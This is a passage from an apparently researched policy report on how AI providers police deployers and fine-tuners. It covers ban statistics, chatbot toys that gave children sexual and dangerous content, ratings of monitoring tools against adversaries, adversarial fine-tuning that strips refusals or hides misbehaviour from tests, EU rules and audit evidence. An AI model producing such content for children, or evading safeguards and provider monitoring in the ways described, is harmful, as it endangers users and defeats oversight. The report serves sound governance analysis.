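| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months. Anthropic may have become much better at finding misuse, or there may have been much more misuse, more users, or stricter rules. It's impossible to tell which from the totals, because they don't include the number of accounts that misused Claude and kept their access.

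A high number of bans can even result from weak prevention. By Anthropic's count, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once. If the network replaced these accounts whenever Anthropic closed them, each round of closures would add more than 20,000 bans to the total, and the network would lose little business. A provider that stopped the network from opening accounts would report far fewer bans and have done a better job.

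The total also combines different kinds of cases. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking other terms, and for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. Someone who used Claude for homework in one of those countries counts the same as someone who used it to write malware. Anthropic also doesn't separate deployers from people who only use its chatbot, so one can learn almost nothing from the figures about how often it suspends a business that has built a product on Claude.

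Software almost certainly makes most of these decisions, because the 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day, too many for investigators to study each one. This makes the appeal results more important. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to nearly 11% of the appeals it received in that period, up from about 4% in late 2024 and 3% in late 2025. Anthropic may have been making more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to admit them.

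Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of all bans, but more than 96% of bans were never appealed, so the total number of wrongful bans is unknown. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, because honest customers have more reason to appeal than people running many fake accounts. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans would give a much better estimate.

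Anthropic also publishes reports on particular threats, which can show that its investigators are able to connect many accounts to one operation, as they did with the resellers. But Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and the reports can't cover operations that nobody detected.

### The teddy bear that came back

In November 2025, researchers outside OpenAI found a serious violation that its monitoring had apparently missed or not acted on. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) describes tests of four toys containing chatbots. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear that came from the Singapore company FoloToy and used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With the child's age set to five, it explained bondage to the researchers and asked them what they thought would be the most fun to explore.

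Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI suspended FoloToy soon afterwards. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that the company monitors developers and enforces its rules. OpenAI may already have been looking into FoloToy when PIRG published, but it has given no public sign of that.

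OpenAI probably had enough information to find the problem itself. Kaspersky's *Knives, kinks, and shooters* summarizes PIRG's finding that manufacturers set up these toys to act as a child's best friend. Kumma's instructions to the model would therefore probably have shown that its users were children, and a classifier could have flagged sexual content in the same conversations. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy had built its own filters instead of using OpenAI's. OpenAI's optional tools thus gave no protection, and any detection had to come from checks that OpenAI ran itself.

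Even good monitoring by OpenAI would have missed some of the danger. Kumma's owners could choose among models from several companies. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear also told testers where to find knives, pills and matches when using a model from Mistral. OpenAI would not have had those conversations in its logs. When a product switches between providers, only the deployer can see everything it does.

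FoloToy took all its toys off sale. MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that the company had begun selling them again by November 25, after what FoloToy called "a full week of rigorous review". OpenAI had suspended the company less than two weeks earlier.

Reports differ on which model Kumma then used. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's customer portal, but could not tell which model was the default. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access. In December he wrote more firmly that the bear was running GPT-5 models, but gave no new evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI still said that FoloToy's access was revoked. FoloToy's *Building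 AI Toys for Families* says only that its toys do not rely on a single model provider by default.

According to the best-supported account, Kumma returned with Coze as its advertised chatbot and GPT-5.1 as an advertised option. There is no public proof that GPT-5.1 answered a child through the bear after the suspension, or that OpenAI reinstated FoloToy. Coze is a platform for building chatbots rather than a particular model, so advertising it doesn't establish whether the bear used GPT-5.1.

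FoloToy and OpenAI could both have been telling the truth. FoloToy might have reached GPT-5.1 through a cloud company, or through a new account under another name, while its original OpenAI account stayed closed. Or, as Landymore suggests, it might have been running one of OpenAI's downloadable models, in which case the GPT-5.1 label would have been false.

The bear did improve. FoloToy says PIRG found it "better behaved" in a follow-up test, and it also did well in PIRG's tests a year later. The suspension may have helped by forcing FoloToy to take the problem seriously. But FoloToy was also under heavy public criticism and changed its filters and probably its model, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's action contributed. The suspension may have completely failed to keep OpenAI's models out of the toy.

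### The bunny OpenAI could not find

In December 2025 PIRG reported similar problems with Alilo's talking bunny, which purportedly ran on GPT-4o mini. Conversations with the bunny took about 20 minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma, and one of them had begun with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King*. Because the problem took this long to appear, a five-question test would have missed it.

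OpenAI found no account to suspend, because it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. But a search by domain would miss traffic through a cloud company or an account in the name of a supplier that builds the toy's software. Alilo may also have been wrong, or dishonest, about which model it used.

OpenAI could also have bought an Alilo bunny, clearly spoken a few unusual sentences to it, and searched its own recent logs for those words. A match would have identified the account. Finding no match would have been less conclusive, since the requests might have gone through a customer whose content OpenAI doesn't keep, but it would have strengthened OpenAI's claim that Alilo was not using its API.

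That month, Alilo told NBC News it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", according to Daily Voice. But the bunny failed PIRG's tests again in November 2026. If the bunny ran on an OpenAI model, a customer that OpenAI had never identified had kept its access for a year after the first public warning.

### Whom the tools can stop

Toymakers are fairly easy to police, because they sell their products openly and consumer groups can test them. Ansari's survey deals with harder cases and covers twenty tools, six of them for monitoring. He rates four of the six as deployable now: counting text, separately counting the text a model generates while reasoning, recording the region that served a request, and identifying accounts. The fifth would classify a customer's work by the parts of the model it activates, and he expects it to take two or three years. He considers the sixth, monitoring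 the energy each request uses, speculative.

All seven of Ansari's enforcement tools, which include filters, rate limits and suspension, can be deployed now. He then asks whether each would work against twelve types of adversary: developers, deployers, end users and fine-tuners, each with low, medium or high capability. The table shows his results for the six tools most relevant here.

| Tool | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
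|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting usage | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Filtering outputs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reading the model's reasoning | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Limiting speed | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Suspending access | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The tools work best against ordinary end users. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against an end user of low capability, but only six against one of medium capability and three against one with the resources of a state. Output filtering is adequate against a low-capability deployer but not a medium-capability one. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can expose a user's attempt to trick it, but a deployer can turn off the display of that reasoning. The reasoning may also not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

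Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty tools as inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and the other three as only partial protection. This is largely because he assumes that such a deployer would run the model on its own computers, without the provider's filters and logs. The result is less informative about a government agency that uses an ordinary API account, since the provider could still see and suspend that account. Speed limits retain some value even in Ansari's scenario because he thinks the deployer would still need commercial platforms to operate at a large scale.

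These ratings are informed judgments based largely on companies' documentation, and Ansari did not test the systems by attacking them. A second person rated seven of the twenty tools for readiness, and matched Ansari's ratings on five and differed by one step on the other two. That is reassuring about which tools exist, but the second person did not check the ratings of how well the tools work against adversaries. Invoice fraud needs little technical skill, so a fraudster might count as a low-capability deployer and still escape a filter that wasn't designed to detect fraud.

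Deployers who fine-tune a model can remove its tendency to refuse, which defeats any safeguard that depends on the model's own behavior. A separate classifier, a rate limit and the power to suspend the account can still work after such training, but only while the model runs on computers that the provider or its host controls.

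## Fine-tuning services and downloadable weights

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the person doing it has no bad intentions. The provider's options depend on whose computers do the training. If the letter-writing company uses the provider's fine-tuning service, the provider can check the customer, the training data and the finished model, and can still switch that model off a year later. If the company downloads the weights, the provider has to do almost everything before releasing them.

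### Controls on a fine-tuning service

A provider can start by limiting who may fine-tune and which models they may use. In June 2026 OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company was already recommending the newer GPT-5.5 to some developers in May. Keeping newer models out of the fine-tuning service limits the capabilities a malicious customer can get from it.

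OpenAI's decision to close the service is weaker evidence of care. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI justified the decision to developers by citing its newer models, which apparently need less fine-tuning. After turning away new organizations, OpenAI planned to cut off customers that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days. That rule removes inactive customers, whether or not they are trustworthy. Williams and colleagues suggest a more relevant rule, that providers refuse anyone who has previously modified a model in breach of their obligations. This would require a central register, because a customer that one provider has banned could otherwise apply to another.

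The provider can then screen the training data. When a file fails, Microsoft doesn't charge for the job and tells the customer which categories of harmful content caused the failure, so an honest customer can fix the file. Microsoft's sample message lists hate, self-harm and violence. But like Google's adjustable filters, those categories don't cover fraud.

Testing the finished model can catch problems that screening missed, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that it tests all fine-tuned models. Both screening and testing have known weaknesses. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a harmful training file can look completely innocent, and that the resulting model can behave well in tests and misbehave only under conditions the attacker knows. If a model misbehaves on one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 random requests will miss the problem 99% of the time. Williams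 and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, despite dataset inspection and filters on inputs and outputs.

The checks also block harmless work. In October 2025 a developer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI had rejected clean training data as unsafe, and pointed to many similar complaints. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another developer described training a model to plan data analysis. It passed OpenAI's tests, but when the developer repeated the job with the same data and settings, the new model failed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the fault was in the tests. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, so they can't show how common false alarms are, but they do suggest that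 a provider should record which version of a test each model passed.

Since both checks can miss a harmful model, the provider also needs to watch how customers use their models. The provider knows what each customer trained the model to do, which helps it spot unexpected use. If a model trained on business letters starts receiving questions about toxins, somebody should review the account. OpenAI may also block an individual end user's identifying code over suspicious biological or chemical activity.

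If a customer's fine-tuned model proves harmful, the provider can withdraw it without closing the account. The customer still has the training file, however, and can repeat the fine-tuning with another provider or on downloaded weights. The provider could at least keep a digital fingerprint of the file to recognize it if someone uploads it from a new account.

### Before the weights are public

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, lists 15 measures for downloadable models. It followed a 2024 workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub, a site where developers share code. Ten of the measures aim to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. The emphasis on prevention makes sense because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

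Testing a model before releasing its weights differs from testing one on an API, because a downloader may remove the safeguards. The provider should therefore test what the model could do without them, as well as testing the finished model. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could exempt people who alter a model's safeguards from further duties if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without those safeguards. A provider with that result would have a strong argument for releasing the weights.

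The provider also needs a safety margin, because later users can make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Davidson and colleagues examined techniques for improving a model after its original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A provider that finds its model just short of a dangerous ability should therefore assume that somebody will soon give the model that ability.

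Removing dangerous material from the training data should limit misuse even when someone gets past the model's refusals. For example, a model trained without detailed work on dangerous viruses should be less able to provide that information. But a person who already has the missing material could supply it later, and the removal may make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Removal also does not help against invoice fraud, because the ability to write real invoices is enough to write false ones.

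The provider can also release the model in stages. It might offer the model through an API for six months, study the misuse it finds, and then decide whether to release the weights. This gives it evidence from real customers while it can still withhold the weights. A competitor may release a similar model in the meantime, which would reduce the benefit of waiting, but the evidence would still have some value.

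With a gated download, people must identify themselves or accept conditions before they get the weights. A gate need not disqualify a model from the EU's exemption for open-source models. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow reasonable safety measures such as user verification, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The provider must use any personal data it collects only for security, not for commercial gain. A gate lets the provider turn away people it already distrusts and show that the others saw the terms, but it does very little once an approved user posts a copy elsewhere.

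After release, the provider depends on the sites that host models. Srikumar and colleagues illustrate how the work of preventing harm is divided with the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The provider screens its training data, the fine-tuner adds filters, the hosting site removes models tailored to produce such images, and the application developer gives victims a way to report the images. The provider can help by telling the site about harmful variants. If the site also runs models for its users, it may be able to monitor their use much as an application developer does.

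Removing a file from a site does not undo what people have already done with it. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, but several companies had already trained models on it (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*). Similarly, a notice about a harmful model will not disable existing copies, though it should make the model harder for new users to find.

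### Whether license restrictions survive

A provider can try to restrict later use through the license, but many standard licenses are unsuitable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that the popular Apache 2.0 license grants rights too broad to allow any restriction on how people use a model. Of the models the paper examined, 17.8% had custom licenses that included a usage policy. Another 3.4% belonged to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate policy. Gemma's license requires anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to include the agreement, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

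Such clauses work only if each person in the chain passes them on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada studied whether this happens when applications on GitHub use models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They chose 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for the models' names, and analyzed the code to confirm that each application loaded the model. The application's license conflicted with the model's in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%. About 85% of the conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific license, which often restricts use, and an application with a permissive license such as MIT, which allows almost any use.

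The group's two later studies, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) and the newest, *Don't Trust the Label*, also traced the datasets behind each model. *Permissive-Washing* checked whether people preserved even the simple copyright notices that permissive licenses require.

| Study | Sample | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| *From Hugging Face to GitHub* | 6,999 models in use across 136,375 GitHub repositories | AI-specific licenses: 0.4% from model to application |
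| *Don't Trust the Label* | 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all declared a license | AI-specific licenses: 4.2% from model to application. Permissive licenses: 95.1% from dataset to application |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 28,724 chains with permissive licenses throughout | Models' copyright notices: kept by 5.75% of applications, where the model supplied proper ones |

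The 0.4% and 4.2% figures come from different samples, so the increase does not show that developers became more careful. Both figures are extremely low. StarCoder, a model for writing code, is typical. 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a license had dropped StarCoder's AI-specific license.

However, the studies measure license labels, and a missing label is not always a violation. A developer may put a permissive license on an application's own code and have the application download the model from its original page, where the model's terms still apply. The 35.5% figure also depends on how one reads the licenses. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, which lacks rules for AI-specific licenses, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links. Many AI licenses require applications to pass on the model's terms, and the researchers'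 own rules count a failure to do so as a conflict.

Most of the loss is probably due to carelessness. Developers also drop notices that take no effort to keep and restrict nothing, and a developer planning fraud would have little reason to change a license label first. The group estimates that choosing a different license for the application would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers about two million models on Hugging Face, likewise finds that licenses tend to become more open as people adapt models. It suggests that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

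None of these studies counted misuse, and whether a developer keeps the notices does not show whether it uses the model harmfully. The figures do undermine a provider's claim that its restrictions reached the people building products on its model. Someone who gets a model from an intermediary may never have seen the original terms, so a provider that relies on its license should check whether popular variants still carry it and ask hosting sites to correct those that do not.

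### When a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of their own. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

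Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The letter-writing company would become a provider if its fine-tuning took more than 10²⁴. Most fine-tuning needs less than 1% of the original compute, which here would be 3 × 10²² operations, or 3% of the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

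If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original training took, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. If the model in the example has no systemic risk, the company's limit drops from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²² operations, and its fine-tuning is only just below that. A provider can therefore reduce much of the uncertainty for companies that fine-tune its model by publishing its training compute.

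For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data have to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version counts as having systemic risk too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

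The guidelines leave open who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes through an API. They call for a case-by-case assessment, in which control of the weights may be an important factor. A provider that runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers may therefore remain responsible for the tuned model, even though the customer chose the data.

The test's main weakness is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A small fine-tuning job that removes a model's refusals could be far more dangerous than a huge one that teaches it Finnish, yet only the huge one might cross the threshold. The guidelines call the figure indicative, which gives the Commission some flexibility, but the FAQ presents it as the test. Neither document is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations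 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and plans to use formal powers when those fail.

Before the guidelines came out, Williams and colleagues proposed a test that addresses this weakness. It would apply only to models that regulation already covers. A modifier would have duties, however little compute it used, if it had knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer. It would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it. This test would catch dangerous modifications that use little compute, but regulators would have to prove what the modifier knew or had reason to believe,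 which is harder than measuring compute.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of new or increased risks. They would also use it to decide who counts as a manufacturer under the EU's Product Liability Directive, so that a company that substantially modifies a model would take on regulatory duties and liability for defects together.

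### Who should answer for an altered model

Supporters of open release argue that duties should fall mainly on whoever modifies the model. Srikumar and colleagues count accountability, innovation, competition and safety research among the benefits of openness. The modifier also knows things that the original provider can't know. Hacker and Holweg imagine a fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because the training data included news reports of similar accusations at the same organization. The original provider never saw those reports and could not have prevented the error. They think the provider should generally not be liable for problems that come only from how someone else applies the model, with narrow exceptions such as failing to give adequate instructions or warnings.

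They also suggest assigning blame by keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same requests. If the original doesn't make the accusation, the fault probably came from the modification. This is sensible for accidents, but it can mislead when someone has deliberately removed a model's safeguards. The original model will refuse to help make a weapon and the altered one will help, so the comparison will suggest that the modifier is to blame. But the dangerous knowledge may already have been in the original weights, which the provider chose to publish.

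That is the best argument for treating some releases as unreasonable in themselves. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, a single malicious downloader might cause a catastrophe, and the provider could do nothing to stop that person. A duty on the modifier would do little to prevent this, since someone planning mass murder will not register with a regulator. The argument is much weaker for invoice fraud. Many available models can write an invoice, so withholding one more would prevent very little fraud and deprive honest users of its benefits.

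Williams and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect regulators will need to require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They propose seven kinds of duty but concede that many would be impractical for open models. The table applies each duty to both routes.

| Duty on the original provider | On its own fine-tuning service | With downloadable weights |
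|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous modifications | Test every tuned model | Test before release only |
| Monitor modifications | Inspect training files and traffic | Look for public variants |
| Restrict modifications | Refuse a job or limit its size | Forbid them in the license |
| Vet customers | Check them before the first job | Check them at a gated download |
| Leave a safety margin | Adjust it as evidence arrives | Set it before release |
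| State which modifications are forbidden | Enforce by ending access | Enforce through courts or hosting sites |
| Share information about risks | Notify each customer | Publish it with the weights |

Modifiers could also have duties, such as updating the documentation, testing the altered model, restoring safeguards and reporting incidents to the original developer. Williams and colleagues would begin with voluntary guidance for both sides and impose binding duties on modifiers only if serious harm continued despite the rules for original developers. They worry that early regulation would burden thousands of small firms, many of which lack the information to judge the risk. This sequence seems right for honest modifiers, who mostly need to know what the original provider found in its tests. But for a while, regulators might have no direct power over someone who deliberately makes a model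 dangerous.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new EU ban that goes further, prohibiting AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems built for that purpose and systems that a company puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such output. Companies had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban applies to AI systems, so a company that publishes only the weights of an image model may argue that the duty belongs to whoever turns them into an application.

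## Audits and outside testing of deployers

A provider can't see much of what a deployer builds around its model. API traffic doesn't show, for example, whether a toy company's staff test each new version before selling it. To find out, the provider has to ask the deployer, inspect it or try its product.

### Five ways to check a deployer

In self-certification, the deployer signs a statement, perhaps once a year, that it is following the usage policy. This costs almost nothing and can catch honest mistakes. For example, a company that has to declare that all its users are adults may realize that it has never asked their ages. A dishonest company will sign anyway, but a false statement gives the provider a clear reason to close the account.

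In a document review, the provider reads the deployer's policies, test results and staff records. If the letter-writing company ranks job applicants, its records might show that nobody has ever overruled the model. But the company could write a convincing policy just before the review, and the policy might describe a filter that its engineers switched off months ago.

If the contract gives the provider a right to audit the deployer, an inspection could find the disabled filter. The provider or its auditor examines the deployer's systems, chooses which logs to read and interviews employees. The contract has to settle what the auditor may see and how much notice the deployer gets, because a deployer with two weeks' notice could switch the filter back on before the inspection.

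In unannounced testing, someone buys the deployer's product and uses it like any other customer, as consumer groups have done with AI toys. The tester gets what real users get, including faults the deployer doesn't know about. But a tester needs many conversations to find uncommon faults. If one conversation in 50 goes wrong, a tester who has five conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and one who has 100 has about an 87% chance. An outside tester also can't see how the deployer stores data or whether anyone reviews the model's recommendations.

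In independent certification, an outside body checks the deployer against a published standard and issues a certificate. Several providers can rely on the same certificate, which saves money. But the deployer may change its model the day after it is certified, and the assessor may have missed something obvious. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a Pakistani factory that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

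These checks work best on careless deployers. If the letter-writing company is producing false invoices, it will sign the statement, show the inspector nothing suspicious, and send a test customer a well-written letter. The provider is more likely to catch it by examining the company's traffic.

### What AI providers are known to do

No major AI provider has been shown to audit its deployers routinely. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main terms include a right to inspect deployers. Either company may have stronger rights in separate guidelines or negotiated contracts, and either could be testing customers' products without announcing it.

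A right to audit would not be enough to show that a provider took reasonable steps, because the provider may never use it. To show that it audits routinely, a provider would have to publish how many deployers it examined in a year, how it chose them, how many failed and what happened to those that did. Anthropic's published totals of bans and appeals don't include any of this information.

### Facebook's developers after 2020

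Facebook has been under a legal duty to check outside developers since April 2020, when the order that settled the government's 2019 complaint took effect. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* sets out what Facebook must do about developers whose apps or websites receive its users' data:

- Each developer must certify every year that it complies with Facebook's terms, and state why it needs each type of data.
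- Facebook must cut off any type of data that the developer does not certify. If the developer doesn't complete the certification at all, Facebook must cut off everything unless the developer corrects this within 30 days at most.
- Facebook must monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and through assessments, audits or other testing at least once every 12 months.
- When a developer breaks the terms, Facebook may consider only how serious the violation is, the developer's malice or past violations, and the law.

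The last duty is the most useful for AI providers to copy, because it rules out leniency toward developers that bring in revenue. The third is looser than it looks, because its wording appears to let Facebook run technical tests without ever inspecting a developer's own systems.

The order also requires an independent assessor to examine Facebook's whole privacy program every two years, after an initial assessment. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti, and FTC staff and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered the six months to April 2021. Protiviti found that the main elements of an effective program were in place but "substantial additional work" and more investment were necessary.

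The public version of the order to show cause redacts most of the details, including those about developers, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook failed to audit its developers, audited them badly, or only kept poor records of the audits. The FTC does say that the problems involving developers were particularly significant because they were in the same areas that had led to its previous case.

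Facebook's failure to enforce one of its limits on apps is publicly documented in detail. In 2018 it promised that an app could no longer collect a person's nonpublic data if that person had not used the app for 90 days. Its software checked whether the person making a request was still active, but when an app requested data about that person's friends, the software didn't check whether the friends had stopped using the app. If Alice still played a game that her friend Bob had abandoned, the game could use Alice's account to keep collecting Bob's information.

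This lasted more than two years and affected about 17.4 million people. For most of them, apps requested only facts that rarely change, such as a birthday, but for 1.6 million the apps requested photos, likes and similar data. Facebook's engineers had written the check in about three weeks and had not tested whether it covered friends. One of them noticed the gap in June 2020, and Facebook told the FTC 13 days later.

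No developer had to break a rule for this to happen, so a yearly certification would have missed it. Someone could have found it by letting a test account go inactive and then trying to retrieve its data through a friend's account. After suspending a deployer, an AI provider should similarly check whether the deployer's product can still reach the model through a cloud company or a second account.

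Facebook discovered another fault by accident. Its Messenger Kids app was supposed to let children talk only to people their parents had approved, but a coding mistake let 5,658 users join group chats with unapproved people. An employee found the fault much as an unannounced product test might have, by noticing that his own child was talking to someone who hadn't been approved.

### The FTC's case against Meta

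In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order. It alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to run an effective privacy program and had misled users about inactive apps and Messenger Kids. The proposed changes would stop Meta from releasing any new product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its program had no material gaps. They would also bar it from making money from the data of users under 18. Insurance Journal reported that Meta called the case a "political stunt" and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading program.

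In its formal response, Meta (2024) denied violating any order and accused the FTC of confusing gaps in a program with an ineffective program. The distinction is reasonable, since under the US sentencing guidelines a program can be effective even if it failed to prevent an offense, and the program Protiviti examined was only six months old. But an assessor's criticisms need to have consequences, or the company has no reason to fix what the assessor finds. A sensible compromise would be to give the company a deadline for each gap and penalize it for any that remain.

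No court has decided whether Meta's program was adequate, because Meta and the FTC are still arguing over whether the FTC may change the order. In March 2024, a federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's proceeding (The Star, *FTC can reopen Meta privacy case despite $5 billion fine, court rules*, 2024). In January 2025, the FTC concluded that it had the power to modify such orders (*Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). In May 2025, the appeals court told the judge who had approved the settlement to consider Meta's objections (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government opposed Meta's renewed motion in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt*, 2026). In late 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court that approved the settlement has authority over it (Law360,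 *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

Meanwhile, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The penalty is five times the 2019 settlement. The lies included statements Meta made after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an outside developer's app. An AI provider should therefore be careful not to claim that it audits its deployers unless it does.

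### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Facebook case shows what a regulator can demand, but not whether audits change behavior. The best evidence on that comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new way of organizing environmental audits at 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

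Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

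Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The cheating is easy to see in the readings for airborne particles. An auditor who wants to protect a client without attracting attention will report a figure slightly below the legal limit, so the table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
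|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some firms audited under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms.

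Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

The number of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

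Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The system cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. The experiment ran for only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

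### Which factory auditors find more

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Clothing brands and other buyers usually commissioned the audits to check on their suppliers. The average audit found 6.5 violations, such as child labor, excessive hours or blocked fire exits.

| Circumstance | Difference in violations found |
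|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| One of the auditors had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team included women, compared with all-male teams | About 6–7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |
| The audit was unannounced | No significant difference |

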